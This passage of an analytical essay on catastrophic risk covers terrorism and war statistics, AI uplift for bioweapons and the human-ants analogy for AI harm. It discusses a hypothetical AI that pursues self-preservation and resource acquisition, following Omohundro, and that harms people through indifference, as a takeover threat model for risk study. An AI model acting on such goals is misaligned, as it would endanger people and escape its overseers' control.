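The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they often do not. On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Two weeks later another group tried to copy them, but none of their main charges exploded. Such clustering lowers the chance of at least one attack for a given number of attackers. If there is one attacker a year on average but attackers always act in groups of five, the yearly chance of an attack falls from 63 to 18 per cent. But imitation can add attackers who would otherwise have done nothing. Bostrom expected more people to think of using an easily made nuclear weapon once somebody had destroyed a city with one.

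Differences between people matter less than uncertainty about p. Ten people with a chance of one in 100,000 add as much to the total as a hundred with a chance of one in a million, whereas an error in p applies to everyone at once. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the risk with a million people is 43 per cent instead of 63, because there is an even chance that nobody in the group would ever do it. The rate can also change. Better treatment for suicidal people might lower it, and a violent ideology might raise it.

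The formula counts all attempts, including those that fail. If only a fraction s succeed, p must be multiplied by s, which gives the last column of the table. A plan with ten stages that each work 60 per cent of the time succeeds about six times in a thousand. Simple versions of the argument are weakest here, because they tend to treat access to a technology as the ability to use it. But low success rates don't fully answer the argument. Attackers who fail can learn and try again if nobody catches them, and if the number of people with access keeps growing, a low success rate only delays disaster.

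The remaining assumption is that defences do not improve. In the online discussion *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, one participant compared the argument to saying that Spartacus could have conquered Rome with a tank. By the time a slave leader could get a tank, the participant argued, the Romans would have anti-tank weapons. Another replied that inventing nuclear weapons had not given anyone protection against them, and that modern states rely on the threat of retaliation instead.

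Both are right about some technologies. Covid-19 shows why defenders may fall short even if they invent as fast as attackers. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing one took most of a year, and giving it to most people took longer. Defenders may have to deliver their invention everywhere to protect against an attacker who needs to succeed in only one place. But they can also use the same measure against natural outbreaks, so it is worth paying for even if no attack comes.

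### What the records of terrorism show

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined a database of attacks around the world from 1968 to June 2006, of which 9,101 killed at least one person. These deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people, and the deadliest killed 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001 (the database counts that day's attacks as three events, one for each place). For attacks with at least 12 deaths, a power law with an exponent of 2.38 ± 0.06 fitted the data well. At that exponent, attacks become about 24 times rarer each time the minimum number of deaths rises tenfold.

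These figures allow a rough estimate of how surprising the New York attack was. There were 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths. Under the fitted law, the share of these that would kill at least 2,749 people is

(2,749/12)^(-1.38),

or about one in 1,800. The whole period should then have produced about 0.3 such attacks, which means a chance of about 26 per cent of at least one.

This estimate includes the New York attack in the data and treats the exponent as exact. Clauset and Woodard (2013) did the calculation more carefully in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, using 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They first removed the New York attack, so the largest remaining was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the tail of each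 sample, and averaged the resulting probabilities of an attack at least as large as the one in New York.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

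They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier under any of the curves, although it killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. But its estimated probability depends heavily on which curve is right, and the data cannot show which one is. Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal in 2007, but the later paper found it about as plausible as the power law when both were fitted to the tail alone. The curves' estimates differ even more for attacks larger than any on record, which matter most to Myhrvold and Bostrom.

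Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of at least one attack as large as New York's between 2012 and 2021. Assuming about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they put it at 19 to 46 per cent, depending on the curve they fitted to the data. With 400 a year it was 4 to 12 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. No single attack of that size seems to have happened in those years. Islamic State killed thousands of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014, but the killings took place in many places over many days, so they would not count as one event. One decade without such an attack is weak evidence about a forecast of this kind, though it does make the most pessimistic version look less likely.

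The paper appeared with comments by other statisticians, who questioned how best to model rare events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one distribution (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard had conceded that this assumption could not strictly hold, but defended it as a reasonable approximation for the whole world over several decades. Their estimates also reflect the effects of past policing, because the database includes only attacks that took place.

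The records partly provide the data series that Hanson asked for. In the 2007 study, the average interval between attacks in the tail was 6.9 ± 3.7 days from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 ± 4.0 days from 1998 to 2006. Given those margins, the rate of severe attacks had hardly changed. Attacks with explosives became deadlier over the decades, which the study describes as worrying. But if attackers had been able to make use of a fall of many orders of magnitude in the cost of killing, there should have been a much clearer trend by 2006.

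### Heavy tails without unusual attackers

It is tempting to infer from the heavy tail that a few terrorists are vastly more capable than the rest. Clauset and colleagues described a simple model in which they are all alike. Each plotter's attack becomes more harmful the longer he prepares it, but the longer he prepares, the more likely he is to be caught or to give up. Suppose that the possible harm grows at a rate g and plots fail at a rate h. An attack that kills at least x people then needs a planning time proportional to (ln x)/g, and the share of plots that last that long is

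x^(-h/g).

In this model, the sizes of attacks follow a power law with exponent 1 + h/g, where h is the rate at which plots fail and g is the rate at which their possible harm grows. If the possible harm doubles every month and half of the remaining plots fail every month, the exponent is 2. If the failure rate is 38 per cent higher than the growth rate, the exponent is 2.38. The largest attacks come from ordinary plotters who happened to go undetected for a long time.

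The model is deliberately unrealistic, and it is hard to see how possible harm could keep growing at a steady rate for years. The pattern may instead arise because attackers' groups merge and break up. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), this process produces a few large cells among many small ones, and the paper assumes that larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. Attackers in this model really do differ in ability. Both models can produce the same distribution of deaths, so we cannot tell from the deaths alone which is closer to the truth. Clauset and Woodard report that the power-law pattern appears regardless of a group's size, age or experience, which is some evidence against explaining it by large groups.

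The harm an attack causes also depends on its circumstances. A small explosion on an aircraft can kill more people than a large one on open ground. The 19 hijackers of September 2001 crashed fueled airliners into buildings that held thousands of people, without building a powerful weapon of their own. Much of their destructive power came from the society they attacked. Stronger cockpit doors and passengers who now expect the worst have since removed some of that power.

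### Wars and the "long peace"

The study of these patterns began with wars. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, collected records of deadly conflicts from 1820 to 1945. He argued that their sizes follow a power law and that new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that both fitted the data well. The exponent for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths was 1.53 ± 0.07. An earlier estimate for wars, quoted in the 2007 study of terrorism, was 1.80 ± 0.09. With an exponent of 1.53, wars at least ten times as deadly are only 3.4 times rarer, compared with 24 times for terrorist attacks.

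Researchers disagree about whether the danger of very large wars has fallen since 1945. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 had more than about 26,600 battle deaths, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. To test how often chance alone would produce so quiet a period, Clauset kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be statistically distinguishable from chance. If the underlying risk has not changed, the probability of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is about 43 per cent.

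Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each. The distribution of deaths had such a heavy tail that the average seemed to be infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed the data to account for this limit, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. They estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because such samples usually contain too few of the largest events. They also found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years.

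Old death tolls are very unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb thought the usual figure of 13 million might be ten times too high. When they varied the figures within the range of published estimates and left out some of the conflicts, the tail of the distribution of death tolls hardly changed. Working in orders of magnitude makes such errors matter less.

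Their main opponent was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that violence has declined. Pinker measured deaths as a share of the world's population. Clauset objected that this assumes a war in Yemen should get larger when Canada's population grows. Because population has risen so fast, dividing by it makes almost any record look more peaceful. But the share is the better measure of the risk to one person, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

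Cirillo and Taleb went too far in taking their results as a refutation of Pinker's claim, because failing to find a trend in rare events that vary greatly in size is weak evidence that there is none. Clauset was more careful and concluded only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. Even this conclusion depends on past wars being a fair guide to the largest possible ones. Most of the wars in his data took place before anyone had nuclear weapons, and none was a nuclear war between two great powers.

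Wars also show that large harms need not come from one very capable party. The Second World War, the largest war in Clauset's data, had about 16,000 times as many battle deaths as the smallest, but Germany and the Soviet Union were not 16,000 times as capable as the states in the smallest wars. The war was so deadly because many large states joined it and kept fighting for years.

### Large resources and poor results

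Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, probably came closer than any other private group to the attacker Myhrvold feared. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, and it built its own chemical plant. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring nearly 3,800, according to Myhrvold. The cult had also tried biological attacks four times, but these hurt nobody, and the authorities did not recognise them as attacks until later. A month after the subway attack, McVeigh killed 14 times as many people with a home-made truck bomb and very little help.

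Myhrvold treated the subway attack as a near miss, since the cult had bought enough raw material, by some estimates, to kill millions. Such estimates assume that a group can turn its materials into deaths with almost no waste, which Aum could not do. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a report published in 2011, blamed much of the failure on a lack of hands-on skill. People learn this kind of skill by practice, often beside somebody who already has it, and written instructions are a poor substitute. The cult's secrecy also kept its scientists from asking outsiders for help.

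The cult's failures do not show that nobody could do better, because one group is a small sample and Danzig and colleagues thought that the cult was learning from them. The police had also largely left it alone for years. But al-Qaeda, which had more experience of killing, also sought nuclear and biological weapons and never used either. So far, even groups with money have found it very hard to obtain such a weapon that works.

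The 2007 study's exponent for chemical and biological terrorism is a poor basis for predicting how severe the next chemical attack will be. The exponent is 1.5 ± 0.2, which implies a much heavier tail than for guns or bombs, but it is based on only 19 attacks. The Tokyo attack accounts for about 5,000 of their roughly 5,200 recorded deaths and injuries, and the study itself called the Tokyo figure erroneously high.

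States and epidemics have killed far more people than private attackers have. The deadly attacks in the 2007 study killed about 40,000 people in 38 years. The government and militias behind the Rwandan genocide killed more than ten times as many in about 100 days, and Cirillo and Taleb's central estimate for the Second World War is 73 million deaths. HIV had killed more than 30 million people by the time Myhrvold wrote, and Covid-19 has killed many millions since. A budget for saving lives based on past deaths would go mostly to preventing wars and natural disease.

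Past deaths are less useful for judging a danger that depends on new technology. These figures are consistent with Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. They count more heavily against Myhrvold, who thought that cheap and terrible weapons had already arrived. The figures also show that disease can kill on a huge scale without an attacker. Because a disease can spread on its own, a person who released one could kill far more people than his skill or resources would suggest.

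### Ability, motive and help from AI

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the question in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and that the two may seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to make a biological weapon has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill as many people as possible usually lacks the patience and skill. Amodei feared that AI would break this link by giving the loner an expert adviser. (Whether an AI system might do such a thing on its own is a separate matter.)

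In the formula, p and N are therefore related. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million have the necessary skill, and that each has a yearly chance of one in ten million of wanting to use it, a tenth of the chance for everyone else. The yearly risk is then 0.01 per cent. If everyone gains the skill, the risk rises to about 63 per cent, because there are a thousand times as many capable people and the new ones are ten times as likely to want to use it.

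Amodei acknowledged that the link between ability and restraint has always had exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", had a doctorate in mathematics and sent bombs for nearly two decades. He killed because he opposed advanced technology, and Myhrvold pointed out that the same belief led him to use simple bombs, which killed three people. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had the skill and, if the FBI was right, a motive. But the letters warned their readers to get treatment, which does not suggest that their author wanted as many deaths as possible. These cases fit Amodei's view that training and a wish for mass murder seldom go together, but they are too few to show how strong the link is.

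The other half of his argument, that AI can supply the missing skill, is easier to test. Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted a series of standard virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

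The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. More than nine in ten failed in both groups, even though they had a legal laboratory and did not have to hide. That failure rate fits what happened to Aum. But there were only nine successes in total, so by a rough calculation, AI help could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. People with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

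The participants were also unlike the attackers whom Amodei and Myhrvold had in mind. A determined person could practise for years, while the trial lasted only weeks. A group like Aum might gain more from expert advice than a beginner would, because it already had the laboratories and trained staff to act on it. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial does not show how much newer ones would help. These could give better instructions and find mistakes from a description or a photograph. That would replace some of what a beginner learns from an experienced colleague, though the beginner would still have to do the physical work himself.

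## Humans and ants: harm from indifference

Timothy McVeigh and the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo meant to kill people. Someone who digs up an ant nest to plant a flower bed may kill thousands of ants in an afternoon without any hostility toward them. Writers on AI often use the ant example to explain how a machine far more capable than people might destroy them without hating them. The example is good evidence that mass harm doesn't require hatred, but much weaker evidence that humanity would die out, because ants have survived.

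### From Martians to hydroelectric dams

The comparison is older than computers. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a soldier hiding from the Martian invaders tells the narrator that it was never a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants, he says, build cities and fight wars until men want them out of the way, and then they go. The narrator replies that people are "eatable ants". This spoils the comparison, because the Martians feed on humans and so have a reason to hunt them and to keep some alive.

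The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the ant comparison in October 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints his answers. A teacher said the media often made Hawking sound like a believer in "evil AI" and asked how to present his views to a class. Hawking replied that the real risk was competence, not malice. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably doesn't hate ants but would still flood an anthill that lay in the project's area.

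The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris brought the idea to a much larger audience in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016). People don't hate ants, he said, and sometimes take care to step over them. But when ants get in the way of something people want, such as a new building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". Harris feared that people would one day build machines, conscious or not, that treated humans with similar disregard.

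Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, prefers the analogy of an anthill in the path of a road. The blog post *Elon Musk Podcast* quotes an interview in which he told the journalist Kara Swisher that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us". He added that he was describing a risk, not making a prediction.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* uses the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer the objection that a machine cannot have goals in the way a road builder does. A person being chased by the missile has every reason to treat hitting him as its goal, whether or not it feels anything.

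### What has to be true

In his own retelling, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark says the ants die because the dam builder's goals did not match theirs and the dam builder was more powerful. Stated in full, the argument needs four premises.

1. The strong party carries out large projects.
2. Some of these projects destroy places where ants live, or something else that the ants need.
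3. The ants cannot stop the project, escape from it or make it too costly.
4. The strong party cares less about the ants than about what it would cost to spare them.

The ants in the way therefore die. Anyone who applies the argument to another pair has to show that all four premises hold for that pair.

A dam project that kills an ant colony usually makes people homeless instead of killing them. In 2000 the World Commission on Dams estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. Many lost their land for poor compensation, and some governments used force against those who resisted. But most of them did not drown, because they understood that the water was coming and could leave, and because the builders generally preferred moving them to killing them.

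The fourth premise does not require complete indifference. Harris's remark about stepping over ants implies that people care about them a little. That is enough for people to take a longer step to spare ants, but not to move a building.

A larger capability gap lets humans build bigger projects, which destroy more nests, but it can also make nests easier to save. In Germany, where the law protects red wood ants, specialists dig up nests that lie in the path of new roads and move them elsewhere in the forest. The anthill in Musk's example might survive there. Moving a nest takes equipment and biological knowledge that earlier road builders lacked, but it happens mostly because legislators cared enough to require it.

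The argument also concerns only the ants in the way. A building kills the colonies on its site and leaves the rest of the species alone. Harris drew the much stronger conclusion that the slightest divergence between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us. The projects would destroy a whole species only if they reached every place where it lives or changed some condition it needs everywhere.

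To explain why AI might cause this kind of harm, Hawking cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that an extremely intelligent machine would probably try to survive and acquire more resources whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Humans could then lose the resources they live on. This claim needs a separate argument from the anthill analogy, because humans also acquire resources and have so far left a great deal of room for ants.

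### Indifference, malice and accident

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on the Reddit answers, paraphrased him as warning that computers could become so competent that they kill us by accident, which is not quite what he described. In Tegmark's retelling, the builder discovers the anthill just before turning on the water and floods the valley anyway.

Accident, malice and indifference can be distinguished by what the stronger party would do if it knew about the victims. Someone who kills ants by accident would have dug somewhere else. Someone who hates ants would be pleased, and might look for another nest. Someone who is indifferent would go ahead with his plans whether or not he knew the ants were there. In practice, indifference also causes accidents, because people don't search a building site for creatures they don't care about.

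The weak need different protection against accidents, indifference and hostility. Better information prevents accidents but doesn't stop harm from indifference. Getting out of the way works against an indifferent party, which has no reason to follow, but not against an enemy who wants his victims dead and will pursue them. Wells's soldier plans to keep clear of the Martians and "show them we mean no harm". This would be sensible with road builders, but the Martians want humans for food.

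Indifference is in one respect more dangerous than malice. Someone organising a mass murder needs other people to take part, and they may refuse. Building a dam that floods ants' nests also takes thousands of workers, engineers and accountants, but none of them has to be cruel or even think about ants, so they have no reason to refuse.

The victims may also not understand what is happening. An ant in a flooding valley cannot connect the water with someone's decision ten years earlier to build a dam, and a written warning would not help it. Fire ants respond to floods by linking their bodies into a raft, which carries the queen and the young and can float for days. This works well against rising rivers and might save some colonies when a reservoir fills, but it is a response to the water, and nothing the ants do could delay the dam.

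Ants cannot negotiate with people building a dam, or make a threat that the builders would recognise as one. Unlike ants, people can discuss the danger in advance, but they might still fail to recognise a project whose purpose they couldn't understand, as ants fail to recognise a dam.

### Measuring the gap

People who use the comparison seldom say how large the gap between humans and ants is, perhaps partly because its size depends on what is measured.

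*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate of the number of ants, about 20 quadrillion (2 × 10^16). Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth as much as all humans. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), a commentary on that estimate, gives a figure of 2.5 million ants for every person. Since those 2.5 million ants contain about a fifth as much carbon as one person, one person contains about as much carbon as 12.5 million ants.

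Brains give another comparison. An ant has perhaps 250,000 neurons, though small species have far fewer, and a human has about 86 billion.

| Measure | Who is ahead | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of one individual | Humans | 12.5 million |
| Number of individuals | Ants | 2.5 million |
| Total mass | Humans | 5 |
| Neurons in one individual | Humans | 350,000 |
| Neurons in the whole population | Ants | 7 |

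The last row uses a figure of 250,000 neurons for every ant. Ants would still have more neurons in total than humans unless the average ant had fewer than about 35,000.

The ratio also depends on whether a person is compared with one ant or with a whole colony. A large fire ant colony has about 200,000 workers. If they are of average weight, a person weighs only about 60 times as much as the colony. A single ant would be an odd unit to choose, because a worker separated from her colony soon dies.

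Some of these figures are quite uncertain. Schultheiss and colleagues extrapolated from samples of about 26,800 square metres of leaf litter and corrected for ants in trees and workers that stay in the nest. Earlier researchers had mostly started from a guess at the number of all insects, which its author thought could be off by a factor of 100. The first published count of ants appeared in a children's book that cited unnamed scientists. Fayle and Klimes report that some earlier estimates of total ant mass were as high as 70 or 100 million tonnes of carbon, which would mean ants outweighed people.

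Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, reached a similar figure for ants by a different method. They estimated the dry mass of insects, mites and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about a tenth. Roughly half of dry animal matter is carbon, so ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon. But Fayle and Klimes thought the 2022 count was almost certainly too low. In tropical forests, another survey that included the soil found about 1,000 ants per square metre, compared with 28 to 58 in the data behind the count. People may therefore not outweigh ants in total.

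Weight and neuron counts are at best rough guides to what an animal can do, so none of these measures gives the size of the capability gap, which varies by task. Ants clear food scraps from a rainforest floor much faster than people could, but one excavator moves more earth in an hour than a colony does in years. Ants can't dam a river at all, so the gap for that task can't be expressed as a ratio.

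Planning is the ability that matters most to the argument, and it is the hardest to measure. Some ants grow fungus on cut leaves, store seeds for the winter or build nests with ventilation shafts. As far as biologists can tell, these achievements come from many workers following evolved responses to their surroundings, and no ant seems to have a picture of the finished nest. Human engineers can work for ten years towards a reservoir that does not yet exist, and can change the design when a calculation fails. Humans differ from ants in how they arrive at a project and how quickly they can invent a new one. The length of each species' longest project would be a misleading measure of this difference, because some ant nests last for decades.

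### People against fire ants

People have tested their advantage over ants at least once, by trying to remove a species from a large area. The red imported fire ant, a stinging species from South America, reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s. In 1957 the US Congress funded a campaign to eradicate it. Aircraft and trucks spread two long-lasting insecticides, heptachlor and dieldrin, which killed birds, fish and farm animals as well as ants. Rachel Carson attacked the campaign in *Silent Spring* (1962).

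The government then switched to mirex, a slow poison in bait that the workers carried back to their queen. Over about 15 years it treated more than 100 million acres, counting repeat treatments, and stopped in 1978 after mirex had turned up in wildlife and people. The whole effort, which the biologist Edward O. Wilson called "the Vietnam of entomology", cost roughly $200 million. The fire ants occupied about 20 million acres when it began and occupy more than 300 million today.

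The poisons had even helped the fire ants in some places by also killing native ants, which compete with fire ants and eat their young queens. The fire ants often moved back in before the native ants did.

Australia has done better, but it is still trying to eradicate its fire ants. Officials found them in Brisbane in 2001 and expected to eradicate them in about five years. In 2023 Australian governments committed another A$593 million over four years, taking the total past A$1 billion, and they now aim to finish by 2032. The infested area has grown from about 40,000 hectares to more than 600,000. The programme has eliminated several separate arrivals, mostly at ports, and its managers say the main infestation has spread about 5 kilometres a year, compared with nearly 50 in the United States. If that is right, the programme has delayed the ants' spread, which is of considerable value to the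 rest of Australia.

Inspectors in New Zealand found and destroyed a single ant nest at Auckland Airport in 2001, and found small infestations near Napier in 2004 and 2006. They baited the surrounding land, restricted the movement of soil and plants, and kept searching until they could declare the last infestation eradicated in 2009. These operations cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions.

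New Zealanders found the ants while there were very few of them. Their poison was no better than the Americans' or Australians'. Suppose a treatment kills 99 per cent of colonies. It fails one time in a hundred against a single colony, but against 100,000 it leaves about 1,000. If the survivors double each year, there are 100,000 again in less than seven years. Two more treatments straight away would probably kill the rest, but only if they reached every colony, including the ones nobody had found.

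People can easily destroy one nest of these ants with poison, but the same poisons have so far not been enough to eliminate the species across a continent.

People could probably have used far more poison against the American fire ants, and might have killed them all, if they had not minded the effects on everything else. Americans held back partly because they wanted to keep their birds and cattle and to have milk without insecticide in it. The ants were safer because they lived among things people valued. People might have no such protection from a machine that needed neither food nor clean air.

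### What protected the ants

Fire ants have other protections. A queen can lay more than 1,000 eggs a day. A mature colony sends out thousands of winged queens a year. Nearly all die, but a few start colonies a kilometre or more away. Some travel much further in lorries, hidden in turf and potted plants. Ants are so small that a colony can live under a paving stone, where someone searching a suburb can easily miss it.

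Dispersal protects people as it does ants. People live on every continent, so a local disaster cannot kill them all. But they breed slowly. Even at 4 per cent a year, about as fast as any national population has grown through births, a population takes nearly 18 years to double. People are also large and need fields and water supplies that are easy to find from the air. Wells's soldier says, "If we were the size of ants we might pull through", but civilisation is "all too bulky to stop".

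The soldier also has a plan, which no ant does. He wants to live in the drains under London with a band of chosen companions, rescue the science books and study the Martians until people can capture their machines. Intelligence lets people prepare for dangers they have never met, which might help them more than small size helps ants, but in the novel it doesn't. After a week the soldier has dug a burrow of about ten yards, which the narrator thinks he himself could have dug in a day, and the two of them stop digging to drink champagne and play cards.

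The Rocky Mountain locust had all of the ants' protections and still went extinct. In the 1870s its swarms, the largest with perhaps trillions of insects, stripped farms across the American plains, and farmers could do very little about them. Collectors took the last known living specimens in 1902. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood argues that settlers unknowingly destroyed the locust by ploughing and irrigating the mountain valleys where it bred, a small area on which the species depended between outbreaks. If he is right, ordinary farming accidentally wiped out an insect that people had spent years trying to kill.

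The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze, was closer to people than ants are in size and slow breeding. Chinese law protected it, and few people wished it harm. Fishing gear, ships, pollution and dams killed it off anyway, and a six-week survey in 2006 found none. It illustrates Hawking's argument better than the anthill does because human activity harmed the whole species rather than one colony.

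Musk has used apes for the same purpose. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into small habitats. There are only about 1,000 mountain gorillas, although their numbers have risen recently because people decided to protect them.

Human indifference has also harmed ants, though it has not brought them close to extinction as a group. Farming and building have probably killed far more ants than all eradication campaigns combined. Schultheiss and colleagues found that ants are generally more numerous in forests than in plantations. In an article about their ant count, *Earth harbours 20,000,000,000,000,000 ants* (2022), they attributed the worldwide decline of insects to habitat destruction, chemicals, invasive species and climate change, but warned that the data are very scarce.

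The record supports the claim that indifference can kill on a huge scale and sometimes destroy a species. Whether a species survives depends heavily on how much of its range the stronger party uses. Ants have survived partly because they live in many places that people have no reason to make uninhabitable for them, including gardens and pavements. Nobody knows whether a very capable machine would leave people comparable places to live.

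### What the ants could have asked for

If ants could have decided what humans would want, they might have avoided the dam. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked what they should have chosen. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act as people want it to. Conitzer worries that a superintelligence would have options that people could not even imagine, which makes it hard to give sensible instructions about them. No human can give an example of such an option, so he had ants stand in for people. He assumed that the technical problems were solved and wrote seven short imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants in different ways.

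In the simplest version, humans build bridges for their ant colony and spear anteaters. They are devoted and good at their work, but they never develop science. When a disease kills many of the ants, the humans don't know what to do.

Giving the humans more freedom makes things worse. Humans who enjoy killing anteaters set up enormous anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm, and the humans could not explain it to them afterwards.

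In several of the memoirs, humans are restricted in what they may do, to prevent such surprises. In one, they study nature in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but their duties still cover only bridges and predators. In another, they may only give information, and they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In a third, they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected workers away from the nest but are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

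In the last two memoirs, almost anything is allowed within limits. In one, the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. Humans spread through the galaxy to protect the hill from meteorites and the ageing sun, but the ants can never leave Earth, even if they might have liked to. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

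He concluded that none of the versions is completely satisfactory. Humans who limit themselves to what ants understand cannot use most of what makes them helpful, but when they go beyond it, the ants cannot judge whether the result is good for them.

His method also works on Hawking's dam. Suppose the ants demand only that humans never step on a nest or dig one up. The engineers can obey perfectly and still flood the valley. To rule out the flood, the ants would have to mention water rising for reasons no ant can grasp, or else forbid all harm and leave humans to decide what counts as harm to an ant.

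A fair reply to Conitzer is that most of his failures are missed benefits. The exception is the anteater farms, where the helpers cause the harm. In the memoirs about the fungus, the ants are no worse off than they would have been without humans, and in the one about the sacred Ant Hill they are safer than any species has ever been. Somebody who mainly fears extinction might accept such an outcome at once. Conitzer allows for this, and asks only that people who would settle for it admit what they are giving up.

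He also acknowledges weak points in the analogy. Ants could never have shaped human wishes, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI systems. People can also say in general terms that they do not want to die, which ants cannot do. He thinks many alignment researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, perhaps one that is far faster or better at engineering than people but whose reasoning people could still follow with effort. The memoirs are less worrying for such a system. Whether machines could exceed human minds by as much as humans exceed ants is a separate question.

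### What an analogy can show

The anthill example refutes the general claim that mass harm happens only when somebody wishes it. One clear counterexample is enough, even if it resembles AI in no other way. The example also shows that the four premises can all be true together, since they are true of some ants every day.

The comparison with ants can predict how a superintelligence would treat humans only if both cases share whatever explains the harm. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the properties whose status nobody yet knows the neutral analogy. Here the assumed similarity is a very large gap in planning ability. Some known differences help people, who make the machines and can read a warning, while others hurt them, since people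 are bulky and breed slowly. Whether people would be in the position of the ants depends on what such a machine would want, how much land or energy its projects would take, and whether it would gain by trading with people, none of which is yet known.

Comparing people to ants also assumes an answer about what AI will aim to do. Swisher reminded Musk that he used to say AI would treat people like house cats, before he switched to anthills. Humans have roughly the same advantage in planning over cats, ants and gorillas, yet many cats are well fed, most gorillas have lost their forests, and ants still nest under patios. The gap in planning alone cannot explain such different fates, which depend more on what people want from each animal and where it lives.

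An analogy of this kind therefore can't establish how likely the harm is. If each of the four premises has a 90 per cent chance of holding for AI and people, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is less than 1 per cent. The anthill analogy is consistent with both figures, so choosing between them requires evidence about AI systems.

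## Whether the strong still need the weak

An egg farmer has nothing to fear from his hens, but he would be ruined if they all died, so he feeds them and keeps out the foxes. The third premise of the argument includes the claim that, past some gap in capability, the strong party no longer needs the weak one.

Dependence of this kind is easy to confuse with the fear of retaliation. To tell them apart, we can imagine that the weak vanish overnight. The strong party depends on them for whatever it would then miss. The farmer would miss his income. The United States would miss nothing if North Korea's missiles and soldiers vanished, so it is restrained by the harm a war would do. A strike may feel like an attack to the employer, but it works through dependence, because workers who stay at home do no harm to a factory that can run without them. Hart's strongest man depended on his guards in the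 same way, since he had to sleep.

Dependence gives the strong a reason to keep the weak alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. In the eighteenth century, planters in Britain's Caribbean colonies lived off the work of enslaved people but could replace any one of them. In most of these colonies, deaths among the enslaved outnumbered births, and planters bought new captives from Africa to make up the difference.

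### Why people don't trade with ants

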